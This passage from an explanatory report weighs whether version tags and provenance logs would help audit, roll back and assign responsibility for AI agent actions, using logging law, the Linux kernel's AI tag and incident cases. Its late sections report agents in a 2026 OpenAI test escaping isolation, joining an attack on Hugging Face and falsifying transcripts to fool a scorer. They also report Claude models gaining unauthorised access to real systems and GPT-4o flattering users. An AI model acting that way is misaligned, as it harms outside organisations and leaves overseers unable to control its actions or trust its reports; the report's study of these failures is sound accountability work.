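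To find the 60 payments, the shop would have to compare its orders with its bank statements. A separate code for the tool would help if the shop had changed the tool itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* includes hashes of tool wrappers, the software an agent uses to call its tools. If the shop's gift-card agent used the same faulty wrapper, an investigator could search for the wrapper's hash and find both agents' affected payments. But the hash would stay the same if the payment company had changed something on its own server.

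### Too many configurations to compare

A firm that experiments a lot will soon have many configurations. With 2 models, 5 prompts, 4 sets of tools and 3 sampling settings, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 combinations. Adding a sixth prompt would create another 24. The lists are easy to store, since 120 lists of 20 kilobytes each take up only 2.4 megabytes.

Comparing the results is harder. If the shop divided its refunds equally among all 120 combinations, each would issue only 100 a day. At the normal rate, about four of those would lack a photograph. With so many combinations, some would have eight or nine refunds without one by chance, so the shop could easily suspect the wrong combination.

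It can avoid this by recording a separate hash for each component alongside the combined hash. It could then compare the five prompts, each with 2,400 refunds a day, regardless of the model, tools and settings used with them. But if one prompt has only run with one model, the records cannot show which of the two caused a problem. Hagar's program handles this by starting from a baseline and changing one component at a time, and a shop could do the same in tests before a release.

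### Which differences matter

When a configuration is identified by a hash of the list that describes it, any change to the list produces a new identifier. Nobody has to judge whether the change will make the agent behave differently, whereas the German rules require that judgment for trading algorithms. A programmer who accidentally introduces a fault while tidying up code therefore can't keep the old identifier in the mistaken belief that the agent's behavior is unchanged.

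But the hash doesn't show how important a change is. Correcting a spelling mistake and raising the refund limit from 250 to 2,500 euros both produce a completely new hash. An investigator has to compare the stored lists to see what changed. The shop then has to test the agent's behaviour to find out whether the change matters, as Hagar did with the notes about users.

*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes how an organisation may declare one rule for when two records refer to the same thing while its software follows another. The software can apply its rule so consistently that no entry contradicts any other. Case's test is to look for two records that count as the same under the declared rule but that the software treats as different. One of Case's examples is a version number that goes up with every edit to a text.

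Suppose the shop declares that its refund policy stays the same until the conditions or limits change. Because the hash identifies the exact text, correcting a spelling mistake produces a new hash even though the policy is the same. The shop therefore needs a second label for the policy, and someone has to decide when to change it.

That decision can still be wrong, but the mistake is easier to correct than in trading. A trading firm that wrongly keeps an old identifier records both versions' orders under it. If the shop wrongly treats two prompts as the same policy, it can still separate the refunds later because the prompts have different hashes.

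### Logs that the shop writes itself

A hash chain can show that somebody altered an entry after it was written, but not that the original entry was correct. If the shop's software records release 13 for a refund that release 14 made, the chain will preserve the mistake. It also cannot reveal a refund that the software never logged.

Vispute and Kadam's three independent programs partly address this problem. The agent cannot switch them off or change their logs, so they can catch an agent that misreports its own actions. They offer much less protection against a dishonest shop, which installs the programs and could tamper with them.

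An outsider's records provide a better check on the operator. If the bank counted 12,000 payment requests from the shop's agent and the log contains 11,950, someone has to explain the missing 50. If the shop also sends the tag with each payment, the bank's copy can be used to detect later edits to the tag, but not a tag that was wrong from the start.

### Customers' data and trade secrets

A complete record can contain customers' names and complaints, and the shop's instructions for handling them. OpenTelemetry warns that messages to and from a model are likely to contain sensitive information. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on AI agent security, suggests logging hashes of an action's details and results instead of the contents.

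Hashes do not always hide short or predictable values. There are only 25,000 possible refund amounts from 0.01 to 250 euros, so anyone with the hash of an amount could calculate all 25,000 hashes in a moment and find the one that matches. The shop can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each amount before hashing it.

A customer may also ask the shop to delete personal data from a log that nobody may alter. The *aiAuthZ* design encrypts the contents and stores them separately from the values that make up the chain, so the shop can erase the contents and still verify the chain. The log then shows that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was, but no longer includes the customer's message. This protects privacy but makes later investigations harder, because nobody can work out why the agent believed the customer once the message is gone.

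Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers to protect trade secrets. A firm publishes a signed reference to a log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash, and keeps the contents private. An auditor who later obtains the contents can check that they match the hash. The German arrangement is similar, in that the order carries a short code and the firm describes the algorithm on request. With signed pointers, however, a firm could not substitute a different prompt when the auditor asks for it.

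### Models that nobody can run any more

The tag and the trace are enough to find and correct the refunds made under a faulty release, even if the model has been withdrawn and can no longer be rerun.

Vispute and Kadam describe mock replay, a partial substitute for rerunning the model. Their software gives a different model the original task and the recorded tool results, then checks whether it reaches the same conclusions. The shop could use this to test a replacement model on last month's refunds without sending any money.

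Mock replay cannot show why the old model made a mistake, because it only tests the new one. The recording also has no answer if the new model looks up information that the old one did not. A shop that expects to lose a model could run it many times on a fixed set of difficult requests while it is still available, and keep the results for later comparison.

### Origins without reasons

A provenance record can show where each part of an action came from without explaining the decision. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) proposes letting an auditor ask about one link at a time, such as which policy an action rests on or where one of its details came from. For the coat, the answers might be that the agent relied on the thirty-day rule and took the 180 euros from the order. Neither answer would explain why the agent treated the coat as damaged. Ojewale and colleagues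 acknowledge that their audit trails put events in order but do not show that one caused another.

One response is to record the agent's own explanation. In Vispute and Kadam's design, the agent writes down what it intends to do, what it observes and what it concludes at each step. They concede that the agent may invent a plausible story afterwards or write something empty, but they compare its notes to doctors' notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. Some notes can be checked against the log of the agent's actions. For example, if the agent writes that it examined the customer's photograph, the log should show that it opened the file.

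*Agent Flight Recorder* omits the model's reasoning from the record because the reasoning varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it. The record instead contains the action the model proposed and what the software then did.

The shop needs repeated runs to compare two releases, and they can also give better evidence of causes than either kind of record. If the shop suspects that one sentence in the prompt made the agent too generous, it can run the agent repeatedly with and without that sentence, because the provenance record keeps the request, the prompt and the settings. A clear difference would show that the sentence makes approval more likely, but not that it decided the outcome for this coat.

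## What AI laws, standards and developers now require

AI laws mostly require companies to keep logs or report incidents, but let them decide whether to record the model version. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had a stricter rule for part of 2026. Its maintainers asked contributors to name the version of any AI model they used for a change. They dropped the version requirement within months and the rest of the rule in October.

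### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The list does not include the model version.

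The Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones in technical documentation, which is separate from the logs. Nothing in the Act expressly requires a log entry to point to that documentation. A provider could argue that a timestamp is enough to identify the version, although two versions may run at once during a gradual release. A supervisor could reply that people can hardly use logs to detect a substantial modification if the logs don't show which version was running. The supervisor's reading seems better, but the Act does not explicitly resolve the question.

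The two records must also be kept for different periods. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) need to keep logs for only six months unless other law requires longer. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, the provider may be able to prove exactly what version 14 consisted of, but the logs showing that version 14 rejected the applicant may have been deleted.

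Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves the version running when the investigation begins, but not the version that caused the incident if the provider has already replaced it.

The logging duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, could fill some of the gaps in the meantime, because its purpose includes providing a common model of the information that logs contain.

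Even after 2027, the duties will not cover the shop's refund agent, because the Act does not list refunds among its high-risk uses. It does not list algorithmic trading either. ESMA notes that a trading system may still meet the Act's general definition of an AI system and must then comply with the Act. But a trading firm's duty to log each material change comes from financial law.

### What an incident report must name

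California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the form to include the model version. A developer could hardly describe an incident without mentioning the model, but it could name the model family and omit the snapshot.

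SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include details such as the release date and intended uses, so an investigator could use these reports to date the major releases. The developer decides whether a smaller update is substantial, much as a trading firm decides whether a change is material.

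New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required reports to include the date, the reasons and a plain description, but not the model version. Both laws cover disasters and near-disasters, such as a developer losing control of a model. They do not require anyone to log an agent's ordinary actions, so thousands of wrong refunds would not require a report.

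### Standards for agent identity

An agent can have several identities at once. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent. A version tag covers only the model and its configuration.

Standards for identifying agents are most advanced for the running process. Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten technical and regulatory documents and judged only one ready for production use with agents. That document covers SPIFFE, a system that checks a running program and issues it a short-lived certificate. With SPIFFE, an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent and tell them apart without registering each one by hand. The shop could therefore use existing technology to distinguish copy 212 from copy 213, but it would have to design its own way to distinguish release 13 from release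 14.

An operator who can identify each running copy of an agent can stop one that an attacker has taken over. Reid and colleagues say the controls they propose depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including agent identity standards.

Government work on agent identity has mostly produced guidance. In the United States, a cybersecurity centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper with five focus areas, but Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued an addendum on securing agents in October 2025. It covers identity spoofing and authentication, though authentication alone does not show which prompt an agent was using. Singapore's media regulator followed with a governance framework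 for agents in January 2026.

AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying AI agents, calls for logs of an agent's execution chain, the sequence of steps leading to an action. Such a log would show that the refund agent looked up the order before it paid, but it would identify the release only if the entries also included the configuration.

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to services. If the refund agent and the gift-card agent share a key, the payment company cannot tell from the key which agent sent a request, let alone which version.

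### What developers give their customers

A company that uses another developer's model can record only what that developer discloses. Dated model names are widely available, and some developers have offered more. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint", a code returned with an answer to help customers notice changes in the software and settings behind a model. A company that logs this code may detect a change that the dated name doesn't show, but it would still have to ask OpenAI or run its own tests to find out what changed.

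Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card does not prove that customers receive the model it describes.

A developer's retirement policy determines how long customers can run the model that a tag identifies. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. If a recruitment agent rejected an applicant on the day of such a notice, its model could be retired two months later, even though the AI Act would require the logs to be kept for another four months. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could rerun a disputed request years later if it had also kept the serving software, but its customers would need its cooperation.

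### The Linux kernel's tag

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel by emailing a patch. If a maintainer accepts the patch, its description becomes part of the project's permanent history. The original version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, adopted on 6 January 2026, called for an "Assisted-by" line in that description, listing the name of the AI tool, "the specific model version", and any specialised analysis tools.

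This was only a partial version tag, because it omitted the prompt and settings. The documentation's example, "claude-3-opus", also left out the date that Anthropic uses to identify the snapshot. AI agents could not sign off a patch, so a human contributor always took responsibility for it regardless of the tag, much as a named operator is responsible for every automated order on American futures exchanges.

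Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Maintainers could find the changes that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not guess whether the information would ever prove useful for either purpose (Corbet (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*).

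In March, the program that checks patches for formal errors still flagged the tag, as Van Assche (2026), in *Re: [PATCH v2] docs*, pointed out. On 1 July, the maintainer Christian Brauner asked what the project gained from the tag's detail. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, complained that the history had begun to work like free advertising for AI companies and that most people outside the core group did not disclose their use of AI anyway. Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", for large language model.

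Others had more practical objections. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Chehab (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, noted that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, was already using a script to strip the tags from incoming patches. According to Kicinski (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, the tag matters most on patches from inexperienced developers who simply trust the model's output, but these developers tend to leave it out because they are ashamed or want full credit.

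Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, wanted to keep the tag but did not care which model it named. In the thread *Re: [PATCH] Documentation* (2026), he said that knowing AI had been used was already helping to review many patches. A flag showing that AI was used would be enough for that purpose, whereas Corbet's two reasons require the model's name. No maintainer in these exchanges described a case in which the name had helped.

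Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, sought wider agreement on Brauner's change before applying it, and asked whether it would persuade maintainers to stop deleting the tags. The revised Linux kernel documentation called for only "LLM" and any analysis tools. The maintainers then decided at a summit in Prague on 8 October to drop the tag altogether, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

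They still wanted to know how contributors had made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, quotes a report saying that contributors should put this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. An investigator who later finds a flaw in the code may therefore have to search old emails to learn whether AI was involved.

### How many contributors complied

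Corbet counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. The share rose to about 10% during work on 7.3. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) reports that the maintainers considered actual AI use "far more widespread" and the tag unreliable as a signal. The true rate is unknown, but if contributors had used AI for half of all changes, a 10% tagging rate would mean that they declared one use in five.

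The tags made counting possible. But when Linux creator Linus Torvalds joked in September that AI was to blame for an unusually large test version, nobody had published a count for that version, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

Disclosure was more common among bug fixes. Beale used AI models to analyse the kernel's history and found that, between July and September 2026, contributors made 8,183 fixes to code more than 180 days old. They declared AI involvement in 30% of these fixes. In the last quarter of 2025, before the rule, they declared it in six fixes.

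| Author of the fix | Fixes | AI declared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established: at least five recorded fixes in the previous two years | 2,888 | 783 | 27% |
| Occasional: fewer, but some earlier contribution | 2,146 | 598 | 28% |
| First-time | 3,149 | 1,076 | 34% |

Newcomers declared AI more often than established developers, but these figures don't necessarily contradict Kicinski, because newcomers may also have used AI much more. If 90% of the newcomers' fixes and 50% of the established developers' fixes involved AI, newcomers would have declared 38% of their uses and established developers 54%. Beale also warns that a tag could mean that a model found the bug, traced its origin, wrote the patch or reviewed it. An investigator looking for code that a particular model wrote would need to know which.

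The low rate makes the tag a poor tool for a recall. If a model available before Linux 7.2 turned out to have introduced a security flaw, searching the tags would find some of its changes, but the maintainers would still have to consider about 13,400 untagged ones in that first test version. A tag naming a single model would also have become less informative as the project began to use more models. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that Kicinski and colleagues review each patch with several models.

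Other open-source projects also rely on contributors' honesty. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular projects and found that 137 required disclosure, 131 gave no guidance on it and 13 expressly did not require it. Disclosure is rare in practice. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked for declarations of AI use in 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific projects. The median quantum project had them on 0.43% of its proposed changes in 2026, compared with 4.56% for the median project in the other group. All eight of the other projects asked for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects did, which may explain part of the difference.

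These results are strong evidence against relying on volunteers to label their own work, but weaker evidence against tags on AI agents. A shop's software can add the release number to every refund automatically. Labeling could be automated for the kernel too. In the July discussion, the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev reported that it was easy to teach an agent to add a note on how it had helped. One of the scientific projects had declarations on half of its 2026 changes, but one maintainer was responsible for 1,107 of the 1,145.

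## Incidents tested against the records that existed

Several failures outside the kernel project are documented in enough detail to judge whether a version tag on every action would have shortened the search for the cause or helped undo the harm.

Only a few accounts of such incidents exist, and companies wrote most of them about their own mistakes. Engineers seldom publish a report when they trace a fault in ten minutes or when they never find the cause, although a tag might have helped most in the second case. The accounts can therefore show how a tag would have worked, but not how often a firm would need one.

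### Old code on one of Knight Capital's servers

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers was running old code. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

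The router received parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges. Knight had written new code for it so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which began that morning. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new function, the programmers reused an internal yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

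Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth.

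Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which returned those servers to the faulty version. Incoming orders still had the setting switched on, so the orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

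If every child order had carried a hash of the code on the server that sent it, all the runaway orders would have had the old code's hash and the correct ones the new code's. Staff who sorted the orders by hash would have seen that the old code was at fault and that restoring it elsewhere would spread the problem. With a server number on each order, they could also have identified the eighth server, but not what was different about it.

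The tag would have distinguished the two versions only if the software had calculated it from the code that was running. Knight believed that all eight servers had the new release, so a release number copied from its deployment plan would have been the same on every order. An identifier for the whole router would let a firm meet the EU duty to know which algorithm sent an order, but it would not have distinguished the versions either.

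Knight already had a record that pointed to the cause. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. A hash in a log that nobody searched would have been equally ineffective. Hashes would have been most useful before the open, when a simple program could have compared them across the eight servers and blocked trading because one was different. The SEC suggested an even simpler precaution, a written procedure for double-checking the installation.

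A tag could also have helped Knight sort out the resulting positions. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from. With a hash on each trade, staff could have separated Power Peg's trades from the rest, but they still could not have reversed them.

A code hash would not have revealed an earlier mistake at Knight. In October 2011, one of its market-making desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated quotes from it on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. If the quoting program was unchanged, its hash would have been the same on Monday as before the exercise.

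### A faulty model version at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users.

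ChatGPT labeled the model GPT-4o throughout, although during those days a user could have been using the old weights, the new weights with the original prompt, or the new weights with the revised prompt. On Tuesday, the version could depend on whether the user had a paid account. A tag covering the weights and the prompt would have distinguished these combinations, but a timestamp would not.

OpenAI would probably not have noticed the fault any sooner with such a tag. Before the release, it had already compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Sorting conversations by version helps only if somebody measures the right thing, and users' approval was a particularly poor measure of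 this fault because people may approve of flattery.

The tag also would not have explained why the new version behaved as it did. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. To investigate this, OpenAI needed its training records, which a tag could point to but not replace.

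People outside OpenAI would have gained more from the tag. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had too little information. A researcher who noticed a change on Saturday could have used the tag to confirm that the model was different, and someone who had received harmful advice could have shown which version gave it.

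Restoring the old model did not withdraw the advice the new one had given. With a tag on every answer, OpenAI could have searched the affected conversations for dangerous advice and warned those users, though it could not have reversed decisions they had already acted on.

### Changes around an unchanged model

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around its models. The changes did not affect access to the models through the API.

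| Change | Period | Models affected | Field that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Reasoning setting |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Software build, plus the text sent to the model |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Hash of the system prompt |

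The lower reasoning default and the deletion bug overlapped for twelve days, and each change affected a different share of users. The result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, so Anthropic found it hard to distinguish from the usual variation in complaints. A tag that included the build, the prompt and the reasoning setting would have let its engineers compare sessions with and without each change.

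The reasoning setting would have been the easiest to find, because the tag could have recorded its value as "high" or "medium". For accountability, the tag should also record who chose the value. Users could switch back to "high", but most kept the new default. If an agent made a serious mistake at "medium", it would matter whether the customer had chosen that setting to save time or Anthropic had chosen it for everyone.

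The deletion bug would have been harder. Anthropic meant the software to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Sessions without a long break ran normally on the same build.

Suppose that 5% of sessions resumed after such a break and that the bug doubled their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The build's overall failure rate would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. Sorting by build might reveal that small rise, but an engineer would have to notice that the extra failures came from resumed sessions to find the cause. A trace containing the exact text sent to the model would then show that earlier reasoning was missing.

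Anthropic's own tests did not initially reproduce the problem. According to InfoQ (2026), its staff were using different builds from customers. Even when engineers tested a public build, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. With a complete list of the settings in a failing customer's session, they could have reproduced that configuration instead of assuming that theirs was equivalent.

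The instruction to write shorter answers passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect later by removing lines of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic could in principle have detected a drop of that size in customers' sessions. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, it would need about 2,900 sessions under each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It has far more sessions than that, but a person or program would have to judge whether each one succeeded.

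Stella Laurenzo documented the symptoms without access to Anthropic's systems. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo audited 6,852 stored session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. The files were enough to show that the agent was behaving differently. Tags recording the setting, build and prompt for each session would have helped to identify which change was responsible.

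xAI's chatbot Grok had already gone wrong twice for reasons outside its weights. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt for Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, and an update to the code around the model for its antisemitic posts that July. In May, a hash would have shown that the prompt was not the approved one, but xAI would have needed an access log to find out who had changed it. In July, the tag would have had to cover the surrounding code as well as the model.

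### Serving faults behind Claude's model names

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for longer inputs. The others, a configuration error and a compiler bug, could make a server choose the wrong next token.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's dates for two periods of poor output: 5 August to 4 September for a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and 26 August to 5 September for some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests. Opus 4 and 4.1 were also affected for 56.5 hours. In the worst hour, the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

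The other 84% of requests in that hour went to the same model under the same name, so a dated model name would not have separated good answers from bad ones. The tag would have needed a code for the serving software, its settings and the type of hardware, since Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms.

As at Knight, the source of the code would also have mattered. If the system that distributed requests had written the tag, it might have recorded the server group the request was meant for, not the one that answered it. That could have hidden the error an engineer was looking for, so the server that produced the answer would have had to supply its own code.

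Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). That was 38 days after the first fault began. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the company's report, gives two reasons for the delay, both of which a tag could have addressed. Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' complaints with recent changes to its infrastructure, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Engineers could have sorted complaints by serving code without reading anything users had written.

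Suppose Sonnet 4 received 10,000 requests in the worst hour and 1,600 of them went wrong. If users complained about one normal answer in 1,000 and one degraded answer in 100, Anthropic would receive about 24 complaints. Sixteen would come from servers that had handled only 16% of the requests, so those servers would be an obvious place to look. If only 1% of requests had gone wrong, degraded answers would have produced just one of about eleven complaints, and Anthropic would have needed many hours of data to see the pattern. The tag would therefore have been much less useful at the start of August than at the end.

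A shop whose refund agent used Sonnet 4 that August could have logged its own prompt and settings perfectly and still not known which decisions to review. If Anthropic had returned a serving code with each answer and later published the codes of the faulty servers, the shop could have searched its log for them and shown that its own release was not the cause.

### Attribution among 1,200 OpenAI agents

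In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. It comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had two employees and a contractor working at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

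METR wanted to know which agents had written which of more than 70,000 messages and files. A version tag would have helped little, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main set of transcripts from agents that had used the board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a tag naming the research model would have left 1,074 candidates for a message's author.

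The agents named themselves, but the names were unreliable identifiers. One called itself PHASEONE10841, and another with the same task later chose a similar name to distinguish itself. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a large project and learned only on its third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

The investigators instead traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that had written and read them. For a random sample of 100 messages, they looked for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

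An instance identifier and a timestamp on every message would have made most of this work unnecessary. The infrastructure would have had to add both, because an agent that could alter its transcript might also alter a tag stored there. The agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts, since they believed an automated scorer would read them, and many looked for ways to do so. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained tool calls that misrepresented what the agent had done. METR found only small, obvious examples, but could not rule out tampering it had missed.

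Even perfect instance identifiers would not have shown which agent had persuaded which. One agent coordinated much of the group's work and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed its assignments on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. An investigator would need a link from each action to the message that prompted it, similar to the "parent" field in a provenance record.

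The version does matter for some other questions. METR could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from models other than the two it had identified. A trustworthy version tag on every action would have settled this. The version also mattered for the investigation itself, because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledged that its analysis would not have been robust if the model had tried to mislead it. Anyone choosing a model to read such records should at least know whether it is the same version as the agents being investigated.

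Stored transcripts can reveal incidents as well as explain them. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the review found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Reviewers could have used version tags to sort the transcripts by model, but they still had to examine what the agents had done.

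### How far a tag would have helped in each case

The table rates how much a tag would have helped in each incident if software had calculated it from the system actually running, including its prompt, settings and serving software, and attached it to every action. A "sufficient" tag would have answered the main question on its own, a "helpful" one would have narrowed the search or the repair, and a "useless" one would have added almost nothing. The ratings are judgements based on the published accounts.

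| Case | Audit | Rollback | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Sufficient to locate the old code | Helpful for choosing the sound version and listing bad trades | Useless: Knight was responsible for both versions |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Helpful for confirming the change, useless for explaining it | Helpful for finding affected conversations | Helpful for showing which version had advised a user |
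| Grok, 2025 | Helpful if the tag covered the prompt and surrounding code | Helpful for finding posts made under the faulty setup | Useless for identifying who made the change |
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | Helpful with a serving code, useless with only a model name | Helpful for finding affected answers | Helpful for separating Anthropic's faults from a customer's |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Sufficient for spotting the new reasoning setting, helpful for the other changes | Helpful for finding affected sessions | Helpful if the tag showed who chose each setting |
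| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Helpful for identifying the models, useless for telling copies apart | Useless: the tag would not list what the agents had changed | Useless: OpenAI ran all the agents |
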